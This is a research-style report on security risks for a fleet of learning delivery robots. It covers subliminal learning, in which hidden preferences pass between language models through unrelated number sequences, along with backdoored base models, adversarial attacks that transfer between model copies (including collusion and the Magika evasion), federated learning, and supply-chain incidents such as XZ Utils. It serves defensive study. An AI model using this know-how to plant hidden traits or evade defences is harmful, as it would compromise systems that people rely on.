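The theory behind the effect considers a teacher that has moved only slightly from the common starting weights. Call its change $\delta$. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output now differs from the base model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student is still at the common start. If it takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

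$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's change therefore never points against the teacher's. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step that lowered some error, the student's step also lowers that error or leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

In the toy kerb detector, for example, the base weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and training has moved the teacher's weights to (2.2, −0.6, 0.5), so $\delta$ is (0.2, 0.4, 0). On the meaningless input (1, 1, 0), the teacher's total is 1.6 and the untrained student's is 1.0. With a step size of 0.5, the student's weights change by (0.3, 0.3, 0), so the first two both rise, as the teacher's did.

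A student with the separately trained weights (1.6, 0.9, −1.1) has a total of 2.5 on the same input. Matching the teacher requires a lower total, so the student's weights change by (−0.45, −0.45, 0). Its first two weights fall, although the teacher's rose. Most of the gap between these two models comes from their different training histories, and the student's first step mainly reduces that gap.

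The guarantee applies only when both models begin at the same point, the teacher has moved only a little, and the student takes one small step. Even then, the student doesn't move if the unrelated input doesn't reveal the teacher's change. For example, the input (0, 0, 1) gives 0.5 in both the base model and the teacher, so the student learns nothing from it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't guarantee that the student's later steps stay aligned with the trait. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), as the teacher moves further from the start, it becomes easier to learn from at first, but then the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

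*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that shared starting weights are necessary. It treats the teacher as roughly a random network, which turns a bias into an arbitrary pattern of numbers. In this model, only a student with the same network could recover the bias from that pattern. This plausibly explains why copies pass traits to each other more easily, but later experiments contradict the claim that shared starting weights are necessary.

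### Transfer without a shared start

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the things that two copies of a model have in common. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small public language models that exist in many versions. Some versions began pretraining from the same random weights, and some were trained on the same text in the same order. Published versions that were supposed to have different random starting weights had the same ones, so the team trained replacements for two of the models it needed.

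The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, collected 10,000 filtered number sequences from it, and trained students on them under many settings. They then measured the probability that a student would complete a sentence such as "The animal I admire most is the" with the teacher's animal. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

The share in the table is the proportion of students that exceeded every control for the same pair of models and animal. For example, if the highest control gave "dog" a probability of 3%, and three students gave it 2%, 4% and 9%, two of the three would count. The gain is the median increase over the matched control, in percentage points, among the students that counted. "Data" means the order of the text for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo.

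| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Chance can't explain the bottom row. For Pythia, 5,010 of 26,879 students exceeded every control, while randomly relabelling the runs gave 586 or fewer in 95% of cases. Shared starting weights aren't necessary, because the trait also crossed between Pythia models of different sizes (18% of runs) and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs (14%).

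The shares don't measure how likely a trait is to spread in practice, because the team deliberately tried a wide range of settings, including some that worked badly. The Pythia rows also contain different mixtures of animals. For dogs alone, the four shares are 96%, 54%, 28% and 14%. A gain of 0.8 percentage points could double an animal's original probability, because the untrained models of this size gave the animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2%. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo, the training did little such damage.

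In Pythia, matched comparisons confirmed that sharing the random start helped more than sharing the data order. In OLMo, sharing the random start gave no detectable advantage, and the three lower rows did not differ significantly.

The first row matters most for the robot fleet. "Random starting weights" here means the weights before pretraining. The robots share the finished base model, so they count as the same model in Tang and colleagues' sense. The first row has the largest figures in both families, so although the new evidence shows that traits can also pass between unrelated models, it doesn't make copies any safer.

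### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Copies lost their advantage in a second set of tests. The student wrote ordinary text with no animals in it, and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token, which gives the student much more information than a sampled answer does. Every Pythia-160M student showed a stronger preference for the animal than its control did, and students gained no more from a teacher built on their own base model than from one built on another version. When Tang and colleagues tested larger models and other families, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

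However, much of this transfer took an obvious route. The text mentioned no animals, but the teacher's list of probabilities still included a raised probability for the word "bear". In a version of the training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the team removed every single-token spelling of ten animal names. Transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but didn't disappear, while almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. The signal that remains without the animal names may therefore depend more on a shared base model, though one pair of different models is weak evidence.

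These tests also suggest that sending less data is a poor defence. Using only the teacher's few most likely tokens increased transfer in some cases. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

Fleets that learn continually will contain robots on different versions of the model. Tang and colleagues tested a similar mix by pairing checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different stages of pretraining. They found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately. One version of Pythia-160M influenced later versions more than it influenced a copy of itself. A company that checks a robot by training an identical copy on its outputs could therefore see little effect and miss a problem that appears when another version trains on the same outputs.

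### A shift in the network's internal representation

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how numbers can carry a preference. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal representation to change its behaviour. If the representation of a sentence is (0.4, 0.1) and the steering vector is (0.2, 0.3), the model continues with (0.6, 0.4). Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one.

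The researchers tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the students. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had its instruction. When they added the vector to a teacher without the instruction, students acquired the trait. In the finished students, undoing the learned shift removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

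Under this account, copies have an advantage because adding the cat vector changes the numbers a model produces in ways particular to that model, and a copy can reproduce those changes most easily by learning the same vector. In another model, the same number patterns correspond to something else. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own trait vectors to OLMo, it became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had produced under the same traits.

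Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number sequences with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies. These kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. The teacher can therefore pass on a hidden trait partly through how often it uses each number, but this doesn't explain why training on those frequencies would make an unrelated model prefer dogs.

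The two teams also disagree about the conditions. Blank and colleagues saw the trait transfer only when they trained a small adapter and used an optimiser such as Adam. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M while training all the weights by plain gradient descent, although this needed much larger steps. So fleet operators can't rely on their choice of training method for protection. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or vanishes when the model's general instructions differ between training and testing.

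### From numbers to pictures

A robot that combines language with vision could in principle acquire a visual bias from text. Amjith and colleagues trained their students only on numbers and did not change the part of the model that first processes pictures. They compared how the original model and the students represented unrelated photographs. In 53 of 56 students, these representations moved towards those of pictures of the teacher's trait. For animals and colours, the average movement was 5.44% of the distance between pictures of the trait and pictures of similar things.

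They also connected the students to an image generator. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Students with a preferred colour, pattern or art style shifted the pictures toward that preference by less than a percentage point. The team didn't test whether the students mislabelled pictures, so these results don't show that a robot would mistake a dog for a cat.

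The same study offers a way to look for a hidden trait by translating the change in a student's weights into the words that the change makes more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes another method, in which a suspect teacher produces several different datasets and the developer fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each. The trait leaves a small, nearly identical change in every copy, while the changes specific to each task vary.

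### Could a trait spread through a fleet?

Under federated averaging, traits can spread between robots without this channel, because the average already carries part of every robot's weight change to all the others. The question matters when devices learn from each other's outputs, an approach called federated distillation. For instance, the robots might all label the same pictures and send the labels to the server, which trains a common model to reproduce them. A similar risk arises without a server if a company uses one robot's language model to write training text for the next version.

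*Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, because it uses the effect on purpose. The researchers gave each of three copies of a Qwen model a different preference, for cats, pasta or maple trees. Each copy then produced 40,000 continuations of random number sequences, and they trained a fresh copy of the base model on all of them together. On average, this combined model named the three favourites 94.56 percentage points more often than the base model did, compared with 97.54 points for the separate copies. Averaging the copies' adapters instead gave an increase of 87.76 points.

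Useful skills also transferred. Ten copies of a smaller model were trained on school mathematics and then shared only number sequences. The combined model solved 32.2% of test problems, compared with 10.2% for the base model and an average of 58.9% for the separate copies.

The team also ran a federated version with 20 simulated clients. In each round, the clients trained on their own pictures, then sent the server their networks' raw scores for random inputs. On handwritten digits, this method reached 96.83% accuracy, compared with 97.34% for federated averaging. In the test closest to the robots' setup, which froze a pretrained network and trained only its last layers, accuracy was 63.77%, about four points lower than with averaging.

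Fenoglio and colleagues prove that when the clients stay near their common weights, matching their outputs recovers the weighted average of their updates, except for any part that the random inputs don't reveal. By this calculation, one compromised robot among 1,000 would contribute about a thousandth of its change, just as it would under averaging. But behaviour doesn't always shrink in proportion. In the three-preference test, each copy supplied only a third of the data, yet the combined model kept nearly all of each preference. Those preferences didn't compete, however, whereas 999 robots that recognise scooters correctly would work against one that doesn't.

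All the participants shared a base model, all the transfer was deliberate, and the team leaves hostile participants for later work. We know of no direct test of unwanted transfer between devices in a fleet. The danger is therefore inferred from two findings: copies pass traits through unrelated outputs, and federated distillation trains copies on such outputs. It is also unclear whether a trait persists when models learn from each other over several generations, as robots that exchange outputs every night would. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls for research into this question.

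An experiment could settle much of this with existing tools:

1. Start 20 simulated clients from one pretrained image network and train one of them to label scooters as puddles.
2. Let the clients exchange outputs for many rounds on pictures that contain no scooters, while the others keep training on correctly labelled data.
3. Count how often the other clients call a scooter a puddle, and subtract the rate from an identical run in which no client has the trait.
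4. Repeat the experiment with clients whose networks have the same design but separate pretraining, and again with different designs.

The researchers should fix the training settings in advance, since a wide search can produce transfer that would never occur in a normal fleet. They should also run a version without the "puddle" score, for the same reason that Tang and colleagues removed the animal names. Finally, they should measure how well ordinary skills transfer between the clients. If separately pretrained networks pass on neither the scooter error nor useful skills, the company would be safer only because its robots had stopped learning from each other.

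## Would giving each device a different model help?

Giving each robot a different model would probably make it harder to use one attack against the whole fleet, but only if the models make different mistakes, and federated averaging tends to remove such differences. If all 1,000 robots run the same weights, an attacker can buy one, find a picture that fools it, and fool all the others with the same picture. That picture should fail more often on the others if their models differ.

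Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give a simple limit on how much this can help. Suppose an attacker alters a set of pictures to fool model A. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the error rates of models A and B on those pictures, and let $D$ be the share of them on which the two models give different answers. Then

$$|E_A - E_B| \le D.$$

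If A gets 90% of the altered pictures wrong and B disagrees with A on 20% of them, B gets at least 70% wrong. It may do worse, because an answer that differs from A's can also be wrong.

Giving each device different weights is therefore not enough. Shuffling a network's hidden units changes its weights a lot but not its outputs, so every attack still works.

### Rewriting a model without retraining it

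In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2021) looked for a low-compute way to give every buyer a different copy of a model. Their attacker buys one copy and can query it about a million times, but sees only the labels it returns, not its weights. The attacker alters a picture to fool that copy, then gets only a few tries at fooling another buyer's copy with it.

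Their best method, attractor-based rewriting, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small component to its output. A secret seed gives each copy its own random patterns for every label. The component scores how well a picture matches each label's patterns, and the copy adds that score to the network's score for the label. Tiny changes to the picture can shift the match scores a lot, so an attacker looking for the smallest change that fools the copy usually ends up shifting those scores instead of the network's own.

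For example, suppose the network gives a picture 0.9 for kerb and 0.1 for puddle, and the added component in both copies gives 0.5 to each, so both copies output "kerb", by 1.4 to 0.6. The attacker alters the picture until copy A's component gives 0.1 for kerb and 0.9 for puddle, while the network's scores move only to 0.8 and 0.2. Copy A now outputs "puddle", by 1.1 to 0.9. Copy B's component has different patterns, and if the change doesn't affect its scores, copy B still outputs "kerb", by 1.3 to 0.7.

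A second method, permutation-based rewriting, shuffles the network's scores and adds them to the original scores. One copy of the network might add part of the dog score to the kerb score, while another adds part of the scooter score.

The table shows how often a picture that fooled the attacker's copy also fooled the victim's. The pictures came from three attacks on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The first row needed no measurement because the copies are identical.

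| Copies | CIFAR-10: Boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | Signs: Boundary | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained separately with different seeds | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Permutation-based rewriting | 22.7% | 34.0% | 20.5% | 7.9% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Attractor-based rewriting | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
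| Separate training plus attractors | 3.7% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The choice of patterns matters a lot. A simpler attractor design let 13.5% to 47.7% of the attacks through. The better design lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on the signs. Training a separate copy took 3,800 seconds and storing it took 78 megabytes, while a rewritten copy needed no training and took 2 kilobytes to store. The rewritten copy added 0.4 milliseconds to the 3.5 milliseconds needed to label a picture.

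These rates probably make all the methods look better than they are. The attacks search for the smallest change that fools the attacker's copy, so the altered picture only just fools that copy, and a slight difference in another copy can undo the attack. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, used an attack that keeps raising the model's error for a fixed number of steps. They built it on a CIFAR-10 model trained with a different seed from the target's, and the target classified only 2% of the altered pictures correctly, so separate training gave almost no protection in that test.

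Rewritten copies also share the original network. In the example, an attacker could ignore the patterns and alter the picture until the network itself gives 0.1 for kerb and 0.9 for puddle. Every copy whose patterns still give 0.5 to each label would then output "puddle", with a total score of 1.4 against 0.6 for kerb. Zhang and colleagues assume that protected hardware or a remote server hides the weights, but an attacker can download the robots' base model and work from that. Their tests don't include an attacker who targets the shared network directly.

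### Attackers who combine copies

An attacker who buys several copies can also cancel out much of the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues tested such a collusion attack, in which they assumed that the attacker had managed to reverse-engineer the weights:

1. The attacker averages the outputs of all the purchased copies. With eight copies of one original, each set of random patterns counts for only an eighth, while the shared network counts in full.
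2. They search for a small change to the picture that fools this average.
3. They keep only the altered pictures that also fool every purchased copy.
4. They show these pictures to the victim's copy.

The success rate rose roughly in line with the number of copies, even though the team had also trained the underlying networks separately.

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) responded by varying how much the patterns count for each picture. The patterns count heavily when the network's two highest scores are close together, because the attacker could otherwise change the answer easily. They also count heavily when the scores are far apart, because the patterns can then have a large influence without changing the answer on an ordinary picture. In between, they count for little. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the same collusion attack levelled off at about 15%, even with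 40 copies. Accuracy was 95.1%, slightly better than with fixed attractors.

A second collusion attack left the question open because it couldn't handle more than 10 copies on CIFAR-10 or 8 on the traffic signs, and its success rate was still rising slowly or had only begun to level off. *Adaptive Attractors* also reports that attacks on the attacker's own CIFAR-10 copy succeeded 25.6% to 44.3% of the time, compared with 59.1% to 97.5% for fixed attractors. Part of this improvement may come from the cap that *Adaptive Attractors* put on the size of the changes. Its figures for fixed attractors are identical to those in the 2021 paper, which mentions no cap.

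Both papers used VGG-19, an older image network, on 32 × 32 pixel images. Nobody appears to have published a test of attractors on a current pretrained vision model or a language model.

### Newer tests of model variety

The best recent evidence comes from an attack on Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify a file's type and send the file to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was running the same ones. With those weights, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues could make Magika misidentify about 90% of files by changing 10 bytes in each (*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, 2025).

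The team then retrained Magika with a different seed and kept the new weights secret. Attacks built on one substitute model now worked only 35% of the time. But when attackers trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, they succeeded almost as often as an attacker with the real weights. Hiding which parts of the file the network reads also failed against an attacker with enough computing power. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

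Scrambling the file with a secret key before the network reads it worked better. The defence applies one round of AES, a standard cipher, to each block of 16 bytes. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys still had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google deployed this defence in Gmail.

This method may not suit the robots. Gmail keeps the key on its own servers, while each robot would have to carry its key, and an attacker with full access could still succeed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works because file types differ clearly, and they don't know whether it would work on tasks with subtler patterns. If each robot had its own key, each network would learn from differently scrambled pictures, and averaging the networks' weights would probably fail.

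Another approach is to replace a model after someone attacks it. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) studies whether a developer can train successive versions with hidden data so that attacks on one version transfer less to the next. Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a set of equally accurate models and switching to one that behaves differently. In their tests on small decision trees, the trees that best resisted the attack were those whose answers differed most from the attacked tree's.

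However, the same variety leaked more training data. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave an attacker up to 200 of the trees. The attacker reconstructed the records more accurately when the trees differed a lot than when they were similar. Someone who stole several robots from a varied fleet could therefore learn more about the training pictures, although the experiments used far simpler models than the robots' networks.

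### Variety and federated averaging

Using different models creates a more basic problem in a federated fleet, because averaging needs compatible weights and produces one common model. Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off with 40 simulated clients that held uneven shares of CIFAR-10. They compared federated averaging with fully separate training and with FedEM, in which the clients train several common models and each client mixes them in its own proportions.

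| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on another client's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% |

The clients that trained alone lost only 5 points under attack, but they were already wrong on 62% of ordinary pictures. How different models affect accuracy depends on the data. FedEM reached 81% accuracy on celebrity photographs, compared with 78% for averaging, and 76% on fake news, compared with 61%. Cities with very different streets might therefore gain accuracy from having their own models.

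The small differences that local training creates between models don't protect much. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained clients' models with FedProx, a form of federated averaging that discourages clients from moving far from the common weights. They then attacked one client with adversarial pictures made using another client's locally trained model. Without a defence, accuracy fell below 1% in every test, even when the clients held very uneven data.

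Attacks worked less often as the distance between two clients' weights grew. The team's theory rests on the inequality

$$|L_A - L_B| \le \iota\, \lVert w_A - w_B\rVert,$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the two models' errors on an altered picture, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their weights, and $\iota$ is a constant. Models with very similar weights must therefore make similar errors. The inequality doesn't say that distant weights make different errors, as the shuffled network shows.

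Both teams got better results by also training clients on altered pictures, a method called adversarial training. Kim and colleagues combined it with FedEM and improved accuracy under attack by at least 60%, in relative terms, over adversarial training with ordinary averaging. Xiong and colleagues combined it with an input filter, which raised accuracy under attack to between 50% and 57% on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 but reached only 25% to 36% on street-address digits.

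### Ways to keep some variety

The company could share a common core and give each robot private last layers or adapters. The robots would average only the core. This is easy with a pretrained model, but a backdoor in the core or an attack that scrambles its representation of a picture would reach every robot. Tan and colleagues' LoRA results also suggest that private adapters would add little protection. The company would have to decide how much the robots may learn privately, since what one robot learns in its adapter doesn't help the others.

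If the robots exchanged predictions instead of weights, as in federated distillation, their networks could have different designs and different starting weights. A mistake in the combined predictions could still spread to the whole fleet. Learning from each other's answers may also make the models more alike, as imitation did in Angell and colleagues' tests, so a fleet that exchanged predictions every night could slowly lose its variety. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this would happen.

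Realignment is a third possibility. Suppose unit 1 in robot A's network detects edges and unit 2 detects colours, while robot B has them the other way round. The server can swap B's units and their connections, average the two networks, and swap the units back before returning B's copy. If the networks differ only in the order of their units, this works perfectly but gives no protection from altered pictures, because both networks always give the same answers. If they compute different things, the server can match their units only approximately, so averaging may lower accuracy. In either case, each robot receives the same averaged function with its units in a different order, so realignment could stop someone from comparing stolen weights directly but wouldn't stop an attack from spreading.

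The company could also divide the fleet into five groups of 200 robots, give each group a separately pretrained base model, and average only within groups. An attack that didn't transfer between the models would reach 200 robots instead of 1,000. But each group would learn from only a fifth of the pictures. An attacker who bought robots at random would need about 11 on average to get one from every group, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

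### Letting each client choose its own starting weights

*A New Implementation of Federated Learning for Privacy and Security Enhancement* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposes private starting weights for a different reason, which is to stop an eavesdropper from reconstructing a client's model and using it to learn about the client's data.

In the simpler version, each client trains from its own random weights, and the server averages the results. From the second round on, every client receives the same weights, as in ordinary federated averaging. The private starting weights therefore matter only in the first round, and secure aggregation has to hide the individual models.

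In the second version, clients send only their updates and never replace their own weights with a common model. Suppose one of a robot's weights starts at a secret value of 5 and training raises it to 7. The robot sends +2. The server returns an average update of +0.5, which the robot adds to get 7.5. An eavesdropper who reads both messages knows that the weight rose by 2.5 but not that it started at 5.

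Ma and colleagues argue that this version no longer needs secure aggregation, because nobody else sees a complete model. But someone who sees an update may still be able to recover a picture or a label from it, because the simplest ways of doing this don't need the starting weights. The team didn't test the method against a data-stealing attack, so the experiments don't show how much privacy it adds. Ordinary encryption of the messages would stop the eavesdropper more reliably, and secure aggregation would also protect clients from the server.

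The reported drop in accuracy is small. The team simulated 100 clients training small networks on handwritten digits. After 200 rounds with uneven data, all the methods reached similar accuracy, but the second version did slightly worse than the others when the data were evenly mixed. It is surprising that the second version works this well, because adding an average update to networks with different random starts should often change the wrong units. The paper doesn't explain which starting weights it used when it tested the common model in this version. The result needs repeating on a harder task before a company relies on it.

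The method is a poor fit for pretrained models. The company loses the benefit of pretraining if every robot starts from random weights. If the robots start from a public base model instead, the eavesdropper knows most of the starting weights and can add the updates to them to follow the model. Each robot could still choose its own random last layer, but this would hide only that layer and could make it harder to average.

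### Running a fleet of different models

Variety also makes the fleet harder to test. Training 1,000 separate copies of Zhang and colleagues' small network would take 44 days on one graphics processor at the speed they measured. Testing could take more work. To be 95% confident that a model makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 crossings, the company needs about 30,000 test crossings without such an error. Testing 1,000 unrelated models to that standard would take about 30 million crossings. The company could test a sample instead, but even if 59 randomly chosen models all passed, it could be only about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the fleet had the fault, which could still leave almost 50 faulty robots on the pavement.

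Faults also take more work to diagnose. If one robot drives into a puddle, engineers need that robot's exact model to reproduce the mistake. For a rewritten copy, they need its seed or a stored copy of its patterns. Zhang and colleagues point out that the seller can throw the seeds away after making the copies, which is safer but makes diagnosis harder. If the seller keeps the seeds, it has to protect a list that would let a thief rebuild every robot's patterns.

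Giving each device a different model could help a seller investigate an attack. An altered picture made using one rewritten copy may carry traces of that copy's patterns, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a seller with the right records could use them to find out which buyer's copy the attacker used. This might also deter attackers who bought their robots under their own names.

The hardest problem is checking that the server hasn't sent one robot a malicious variant. Comparing fingerprints of the weights no longer works, because the fingerprints differ even when no variant is malicious. An auditor could rebuild each variant from a public recipe and its seed, but would then hold the secret seeds that protect the fleet. In principle, the company could prove cryptographically that each variant follows the recipe without revealing its seed, but this would add work and would still need testing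 on models of realistic size.

In a simpler design, the server sends every robot the same core, and each robot creates its own private layers. The robots can then compare fingerprints of the core, and the server cannot tamper with the private layers directly. The design still requires trust in the software that creates and trains those layers, which normally comes from the same company as the server.

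## How far does the comparison with software supply chains hold?

The comparison holds well for how a base model reaches its users, but much less well for inspecting, repairing or recalling it. Like a software library, which is code that many programs reuse, a base model comes from an outside supplier, usually through a public download site, and any fault in it spreads to every product built on it. Engineers can inspect a library by reading its source code, but nobody can work out what a million weights do by reading them. Engineers can also often replace a bad version of a library within a day, whereas replacing a faulty base model with a corrected one loses everything the robots have learned since they were given the original.

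### Five points of comparison

| | Software library | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| How many products depend on it | Often thousands, and software tools record most of the links | Often many, but the records depend on what developers choose to declare |
| Whether inspection can reveal a flaw | Yes, if somebody reads the right part of the source code | Rarely; tests find only what the testers think to try |
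| Whether others can reproduce the build | Often, down to the last bit | Not in practice, for a large model |
| How users patch it | They replace the library and rerun their tests | They may have to fine-tune and test every copy again |
| How the supplier recalls a bad version | Distributors withdraw it, and scanners find remaining copies | A hub can delete the file, but not the downloads or the models built on it |

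A program normally comes with a machine-readable list of the libraries it uses, so a company that hears of a flaw can search its products for it, but fine-tuned weights contain no such list. If nobody recorded which base model the robots started from, an engineer would have to identify it by comparing weights. Public hubs also host many modified copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on the hub Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The search finds only copies whose publishers mention the change.

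Reproducing a build means compiling the published source code again and checking that the result is identical to the file the supplier distributes. If it isn't, someone may have tampered with the file. This check doesn't work for a base model, because even an honest publisher with the original data, code and seed would probably get slightly different weights from a second training run.

### Why a new base model can mean starting again

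A library can change internally without affecting the programs that use it, as long as it still responds to the same calls in the same way. Fine-tuning doesn't separate the base model as cleanly from what is built on it, because the robots' training adjusts the base model's own weights.

The toy kerb detector with the sticker backdoor had the weights (2, −1, 0.5, −10). Suppose the robots' training changed these to (1.8, −1.1, 0.7, −10), an update of (−0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0). The publisher then discovers the backdoor and releases a repaired base model with the weights (2, −1, 0.5, 0). Adding the old update gives (1.8, −1.1, 0.7, 0), which detects the kerb with or without the sticker, so in this case the company can keep everything the robots have learned.

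This works because the publisher changed only one weight. If the publisher has to retrain the model from a new random start, its units will learn different functions, and the old update will adjust the wrong units. A LoRA adapter has the same problem, since it's a correction to one particular set of weights. The company would then have to fine-tune the new base model from the beginning.

Federated learning makes replacing the model harder, because the training pictures stayed on the robots. If each robot deletes its pictures after a month, by summer the fleet will have no pictures of snow to retrain on until it snows again. A company that had collected the pictures in its own data centre could start retraining the same day. The old model could label new pictures for the new one to learn from, but the company would then be relying on labels from a model it no longer trusts.

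Every new copy also needs testing. At the 30,000 test crossings per model estimated in the previous section, a fleet with a separate version for each of 20 cities would need 600,000 crossings. The company might be tempted to keep running the faulty model until testing is finished.

### Debian's predictable keys

A fault in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, shows why replacing a bad component may not be enough. In *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) announced that Debian's own change to OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, had made its random numbers predictable. The first faulty version dated from September 2006, about 20 months before the announcement.

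Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, explains that the keys depended only on the type of machine and the process number, a small number that the operating system gives each running program. This left 294,912 possible keys of each size. At ten keys a second, one computer could generate them all in just over eight hours, and an attacker could then look up the private key of any affected server.

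Installing the corrected library did not fix keys that already existed. Debian told users to recreate every key that the faulty versions had generated, including any they had copied to other systems. It also told them to distrust any DSA key they had used for signing on an affected machine, even one generated elsewhere, because each DSA signature needs a fresh secret random number.

Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, scanned over 50,000 web servers every day and found weak keys on 751 of them. The scans began four days after the announcement, and about 30% of the servers vulnerable then were still vulnerable almost six months later. Heninger's figures for 2013 still include 31,111 servers with weak Debian keys for remote login, 0.34% of those that used RSA, a common type of key.

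A fine-tuned model is more like one of these keys than like the library. The user made it with a faulty component, and it stays faulty after the component is fixed. Replacing a key takes seconds, yet many administrators still hadn't done it after half a year. Companies that have to retrain and retest a whole fleet will probably be slower.

### Identical machines with too little randomness

Devices can also end up with weak keys even when the random number generator works as designed. Computers get the unpredictability, or entropy, they need for a seed from events such as keystrokes and disk activity. A new router has no keyboard and has done the same things as every other new router of its model, so it may have almost no entropy.

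Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) surveyed servers across the internet for *Mining Your Ps and Qs* and found that 0.75% of TLS certificates, which websites and devices use to prove their identity, shared keys because of too little entropy. They suspected that another 1.70% came from the same faulty implementations. Their summary, *Widespread Weak Keys in Network Devices*, reports that nearly all the vulnerable machines were embedded devices such as routers and firewalls, many of which create their keys automatically when first switched on.

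Two devices can be in danger without having identical keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Suppose one router has the product 77 and another has 91. Anyone can calculate that the largest number dividing both is 7, and then get 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13. Real primes have hundreds of digits, which makes a single product infeasible to factor, but finding a common factor of two products is still quick. Routers that begin in the same state and collect a little randomness between choosing their two primes can end up sharing the first prime but not the second.

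The team notified 54 manufacturers. Four years later, *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) found that many vendors had apparently never issued a patch.

The delivery robots are in much the same position as the routers. They leave one factory with the same software image, and each needs its own secret numbers for aggregation masks and perhaps for privacy noise. The factory could write a different random value into each robot's secure storage, or the robot could wait until its hardware has gathered enough entropy before creating keys. Testing one robot wouldn't reveal the flaw, because its key looks random until someone compares it with another robot's.

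### A trusted supplier turns hostile

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, came from inside the project. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became a maintainer, and then released two versions with a backdoor, 5.6.0 in February and 5.6.1 in March. On some systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands through the remote login service.

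The attacker hid the harmful code in what looked like damaged test files. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public code repository, so engineers could have noticed a difference if they had built the library from both and compared the results. Checking the signature wouldn't have helped, because the attacker, known as Jia Tan, was authorised to sign releases.

Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor because remote logins were using too much processor time. In the measurements he published on March 29, 2024, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then, the backdoored versions had mainly reached test and frequently updated editions of Linux. Distributors went back to older versions within days.

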